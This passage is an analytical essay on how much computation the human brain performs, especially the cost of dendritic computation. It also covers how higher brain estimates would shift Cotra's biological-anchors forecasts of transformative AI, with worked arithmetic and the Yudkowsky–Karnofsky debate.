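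Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, charging 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one function, or 1,010 FLOP. Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic subunits:

ten subunits: 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP

cell body: 10 + 10 = 20 FLOP

The total is 1,120 FLOP, 11% more than for the point neuron. Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, so even 1,000 subunits, one per input, would add only 11,000 FLOP, or about 11 times the point neuron's total.

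The argument depends on each subunit receiving only its own share of the inputs. If all ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would take 10,000 FLOP. Dendritic branches aren't wired this way, though artificial networks often are. Back-propagating spikes complicate this separation between branches, but Carlsmith expects the dendritic tree's shape to limit communication between them even then. The argument also assumes that no single nonlinear function takes very many FLOP to compute.

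A more serious caveat is that the toy neuron counts FLOPs for all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas the main budget counts them only for spikes. If each input receives one spike per second, about one spike arrives each millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP. Recomputing 100 or 1,000 dendritic functions every millisecond would then multiply the budget by 100 or 1,000, even at 1 FLOP per function.

However, such a large factor may still leave the total within Carlsmith's range. If each function takes 10 FLOP, as in the toy neuron, 100 subunits updated every millisecond require a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, about the same as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The estimate would exceed the top of the range only with more than 100 subunits per neuron or functions that take more FLOP.

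Shaul Druckmann, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, was sceptical of arguments that small multi-layer networks can model dendrites with little computation. He didn't think it obvious that even the compartmental models neuroscientists generally use capture what a neuron does. He also pointed out that the slow current through NMDA receptors makes a neuron's response to its inputs more complex. The toy neuron leaves this out, because its subunits have no memory of what happened a few milliseconds earlier. Adding memory may take little computation, since the ELM neuron imitated the simulated layer 5 cell with 10 to 20 memory values. But that result doesn't resolve Druckmann's doubt about whether such simulations are good enough.

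Other experts disagreed widely about how much computation dendrites add. Several expected a small number of subunits per neuron to be enough. Eric Jonas thought that dendrites could conceivably require anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as simple addition. Some simulations support the lower figures. Carlsmith cites one from 2018 in which researchers fed input patterns like those in a living animal into a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell. They could predict the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function for all the dendrites together.

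Dendrites could also raise the estimate through learning. Carlsmith allows learning up to 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps it within 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If a model instead had to apply a learning rule at every synapse every millisecond, each FLOP in the rule would add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s across the brain. Updating synapses only at calcium events, as in the CA2 example, would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. So for learning, too, how often synapses are updated could matter more than how complex each update is.

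### How one deep network leads to 2 × 10²¹

The high figure comes from counting the operations in Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network. It receives 1,278 synaptic inputs, and each layer has 128 channels and looks at 35 time steps. For each millisecond of the cell's activity, it performs this many multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition):

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

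other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is about 9.2 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. At two FLOP per multiply-add, one neuron needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The lead author of the imitation study told him that the figure for one neuron looked about right.

One of his functional estimates uses EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second. The network that imitates a single neuron would need twice as much. It seems more likely that most of that network's arithmetic reproduces details that don't matter for any task than that neurons are extraordinarily capable.

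Carlsmith describes the result as "positive evidence for very high FLOP/s estimates", but gives it little weight on its own. It came from a single, unpublished study, and he is wary of relying on work he has not examined in depth. The network predicted voltage and individual spikes very precisely, perhaps more precisely than any task requires, and the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. Carlsmith also notes that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do everything that network can.

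*Neuron* has since published the study, and the ELM neuron has shown that a much smaller network is enough.

### The energy limit

The limit method offers a separate check. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

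An ordinary FLOP erases several bits. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's energy could perform only about 10²¹ such operations per second. Existing digital multiplier designs erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹.

The imitation network's estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is below the limit on bits erased, but twice the limit for ideal 8-bit operations and 200 times the limit for existing multiplier designs. At that rate, the brain would have about 10⁻²⁰ joules for each operation. This is roughly a tenth of the energy released by one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, and a single cortical spike uses billions of times as much. A brain whose signals use so much energy seems unlikely to do that much useful computation.

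The energy limit is not a strict upper bound, because a brain could in principle compute while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith puts more weight on how much energy the brain's components visibly waste than on Landauer's principle. The limit also doesn't apply to the computing power needed to imitate a neuron.

### What dendrites did to the final estimate

Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching human task performance requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He gives more detailed probabilities for a particular type of model, one with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. For the minimum computing power such a model would need, his median is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

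| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

The imitation result widened the upper tail of this distribution. Carlsmith lists the computation required by deep networks that predict neurons' behaviour, including similar models of cells in the retina, among his main reasons for assigning 20% probability to the range from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹. The median comes from the estimate for synapses and the simple models of firing. He calls dendritic computation probably the largest source of uncertainty about the computation needed for firing decisions, but his middle ranges already allow for some of it.

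By a rough calculation, the median depends little on the imitation result. If we spread each probability evenly across its range on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 2 × 10¹⁵. If we then delete everything above 10¹⁷ and rescale the rest to 100%, it falls only to about 3 × 10¹⁴. This overstates the effect of the imitation result, because Carlsmith had other reasons for giving some probability to values above 10¹⁷, such as the possibility that synapses need updating every millisecond.

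### Redoing the sum with a smaller network

The ELM neuron makes it possible to recalculate the high figure, though the arithmetic here is not Carlsmith's. The most compact ELM neuron has 5,329 parameters. If it uses each one in a single multiply-add per millisecond, it needs about 10,700 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.1 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. Updating its memory adds too little to change the order of magnitude.

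The 2 × 10²¹ figure also charges every neuron in the brain as much as a large pyramidal cell from the cortex. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which only about 16 billion are in the cortex. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. Without rounding the neuron count or the network's operations, the totals are:

| Imitation network | FLOP/s per neuron | 86 billion neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
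|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| ELM neuron with branches | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Leaving out the other 70 billion neurons would make the estimate too low, but Izhikevich's model could simulate them with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which hardly affects the total. Most of the reduction comes from the smaller network, which cuts the required FLOP/s about 1,700-fold, while counting only cortical neurons cuts them about fivefold.

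The result, about 2 × 10¹⁷, is slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range, so even a model that imitated every cortical neuron's dendrites this closely might not need far more than he allowed. The figure could rise again, because the ELM neuron imitates one simulated rat cell with fixed synapses, and human neurons appear harder to imitate. It could also fall, because most cortical neurons are smaller than the layer 5 cell and a machine may not need to imitate neurons at all.

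### Other estimates, before and since

Some estimates made before 2020 also accounted for dendrites. Carlsmith cites Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 allowed 1,000 calculations per spike at a synapse for interactions in dendrites and reached an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. In 2015 Tim Dettmers included possible computations by dendrites and other mechanisms and reached about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

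Some recent work still uses the 2020 figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it as the benchmark for a human mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from it and raises it to the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹⁶ for the hardest tasks, to account for the brain's efficiency rather than its dendrites.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take about a factor of ten. Its discussion of higher estimates includes the claim that adding dendritic integration, and then slower chemical and glial processes, to a count of spikes raises the total by orders of magnitude. For dendrites, this is plausible if a model has to update many subunits every millisecond, but much less plausible if a few subunits or less frequent updates are enough.

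*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by another, based on storage capacity. The first method assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron per update and 1,000 to 2,000 updates a second, the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire. With one update a second, which is close to the average firing rate, it would give about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

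## How a higher brain estimate changes forecasts based on biological anchors

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to run a system that matches the brain. Training such a system takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to forecast "transformative AI", roughly AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Its "anchors" are biological quantities that might be close to the answer, such as the computation a brain performs while growing up. The totals are in FLOP, not FLOP/s, because they count all the operations in a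 training run.

### From running a system to training it

Cotra puts 65% of her weight on three neural-network anchors, which share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to do what a person does in a second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of activity needed to tell whether one version of the model does better than another.

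Cotra sets F by multiplying a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by ten, because she expects the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than a brain. She then derives P from F, allowing one parameter for roughly every 30 FLOP per subjective second, based on the ratio in existing networks. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

In a worked example, Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, which means a model of this size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example takes 32 subjective seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³² FLOP. When she combined probability distributions instead of single values, her median for this short horizon was lower, at 10³¹ FLOP. Her medium horizon has a median length of about nine hours, and her long horizon about a year.

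The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies that total by 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps F at 10¹⁶ but sets P to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, with a horizon of one to 32 years. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. She approximates this total as 10²¹ nematode worms, each running at 10,000 FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds.

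| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

She later raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸, reasoning that companies could already afford training runs at the low end of the lifetime estimate and had not produced transformative AI. She then estimated when someone could afford each amount of computing power, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

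### Raising the brain estimate

If the brain figure is ten times too low, correcting it raises both F and the parameter count P tenfold. A model with ten times the parameters needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples, so training compute rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to two. Later experiments in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, give this scaling rule some support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports a similar exponent from them, although the multiplier K can vary a lot between tasks.

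For the lifetime and genome anchors, training compute rises only in proportion to the brain estimate. The table replaces Cotra's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ with two higher figures and keeps all the other assumptions. The second figure is the estimate Carlsmith derived from the seven-layer imitation network.

| Anchor | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
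| Lifetime, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁶ | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁴² |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 7.5 × 10³⁹ | 6.6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁴³ | 2.2 × 10⁴⁹ |

In the last column, even the short horizon needs more than the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution anchor. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that evolution's total or less would be enough, so she could hardly accept these figures without raising that anchor too. The evolution anchor uses an estimate for the nematode brain rather than the human brain. Accounting for dendrites would probably raise the nematode estimate less, since a nematode has about 25 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a pyramidal cell.

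The exponent of 1.8 may also be too high for dendrites. Under Cotra's rule, extra computation brings extra parameters to learn. But if pyramidal cells of the same type follow the same electrical rules, one set of parameters could describe all their dendrites, and training would have to learn little more than the synapse strengths. Convolutional networks already reuse their weights in this way, which is why they perform more FLOP per parameter than most networks. If dendrites share parameters too, training compute would rise only in proportion to F, and the medium-horizon figure at F = 2 × 10²¹ would be 6 × 10⁴⁰ instead of 6.6 × 10⁴⁵.

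The delay from a higher brain estimate depends on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. The delays below are relative to an estimate of 10¹⁵. The second row uses the previous section's figure for imitating every cortical neuron with the small ELM network.

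| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Delay, neural-network anchors | Delay, lifetime and genome anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 8 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 16 years | 9 years |

Replacing the seven-layer network with the ELM network removes ten of the 16 years. The estimates of longer delays also assume too much growth. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would multiply several hundred million times in 16 years. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which extending them makes little economic sense. If compute grows more slowly after that, each tenfold increase will take longer.

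### Whether the brain is the right place to start

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the brain's computation is the wrong quantity to estimate, because the computing power AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which changes every year while the brain stays the same. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because machines use energy very differently from brains. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

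He also cites an earlier forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not yet exist.

In a passage closely relevant to dendrites, Yudkowsky finds it wildly implausible that a mind would require simulating every flow of neurotransmitter, because that would mean evolution had left nothing to simplify. He considers it possible, though unlikely, that slow chemical changes inside neurons, such as those that strengthen synapses, matter and take a lot of computing power to simulate.

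Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) treats it as a soft upper bound, because by the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. Karnofsky would take a forecast based on the brain's 20-watt power use seriously if AI had improved steadily with energy use and had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting that test.

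Yudkowsky doubted even the upper bound. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, in which case no amount of computing power would make the brute-force approach work.

On Karnofsky's reading, evidence about dendrites can loosen the bound without making late AI much more likely. Even if the brute-force approach needs a million times more computing power, less demanding approaches need no more than before. A higher brain estimate delays AI only if its builders need to do something close to what neurons do, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects.

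### How the forecast has fared

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson added to her model the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Scott Alexander reviews these changes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and concludes that the biggest error had little to do with the brain.

The error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year. John Crox, who checked the forecasts in 2025 against data from Epoch AI, put the figure at 3. Computing power itself also grew faster than expected, so "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030.

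GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. By a rough calculation, effective compute would grow by that much in 21 years if it increased 3.6-fold a year, and in 11 years if it increased 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, a brain estimate ten times higher would add less than two years, but an estimate of 2 × 10²¹ would add 11. An error that large in the brain estimate would therefore matter as much as the error in algorithmic progress.

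Yudkowsky's objection has only partly held up. Astral Codex Ten notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that scaling has continued to improve models well beyond GPT-3. But he was right that the forecast of 2050 was too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that his point about method also stands, because estimating the compute required was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute required.

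Other forecasters now extrapolate from direct measurements of AI, such as those by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a person would need for the tasks AI systems can complete. Brain estimates are now used mainly in economic models such as *GATE* and in comparisons between human and digital minds.

### Present systems beside the brain estimates

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but one four-thousandth of it at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

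Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to include algorithmic progress since then. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms also improved threefold a year from mid-2020, that would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, half the short-horizon median. With a brain estimate of 2 × 10²¹, the short-horizon median would be about 400 billion times this 2020-equivalent figure. This gap makes the high brain estimate hard to believe as a guide to AI, since AI systems already do much of what experts do.

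Cotra's comparison with animals supports the same conclusion. She estimated that a mouse brain runs on about 10¹² FLOP/s and that the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She saw nothing obviously wrong with that ranking. If brains needed two million times as much computing power, those models would have ranked far below bees, yet they could already write readable English and complete simple programs.

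Developers rarely publish how much computing power their models use when running, but a rough estimate for Grok 4 can be made from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train it. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under this rule, Grok 4 would have about 2 × 10¹² parameters. Running it would take 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second. This estimate is probably too high, because developers often train smaller models on more tokens than under this rule.

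Hardware gives a cruder check that doesn't require guessing a model's size. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts. Reaching 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would take two million H100s and up to 1.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips do more per watt, but Epoch AI puts today's largest AI data centres at just under a gigawatt. A data centre that serves the public also runs many copies of a model at once.

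AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the estimate above, even a thousand copies of a system working together on one proof would need only about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Expert work of this kind can therefore be done with far less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, though we can't infer from this how much computation a mathematician's brain performs.

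Carlsmith's target was any cognitive task a person can do. Mathematics and programming are a favourable sample of these tasks because both consist largely of text and a computer can often check the answer. Performance in them is weak evidence of performance in skilled manual work, or in running a project for years when nobody can tell until the end whether it is going well.

They also don't establish how much computation it takes to learn as efficiently as a person, who can pick up an unfamiliar job in months. Today's models acquire most of their skill from far more text than anyone could read. If dendrites mainly help synapses learn from little experience, the success of these models doesn't show that a machine could learn that way with little compute. Cotra expected the need for this ability to be the most likely reason training would require a long horizon. In her formula, lengthening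 the horizon from 32 seconds to a year per example multiplies training compute by a million, regardless of the brain estimate.
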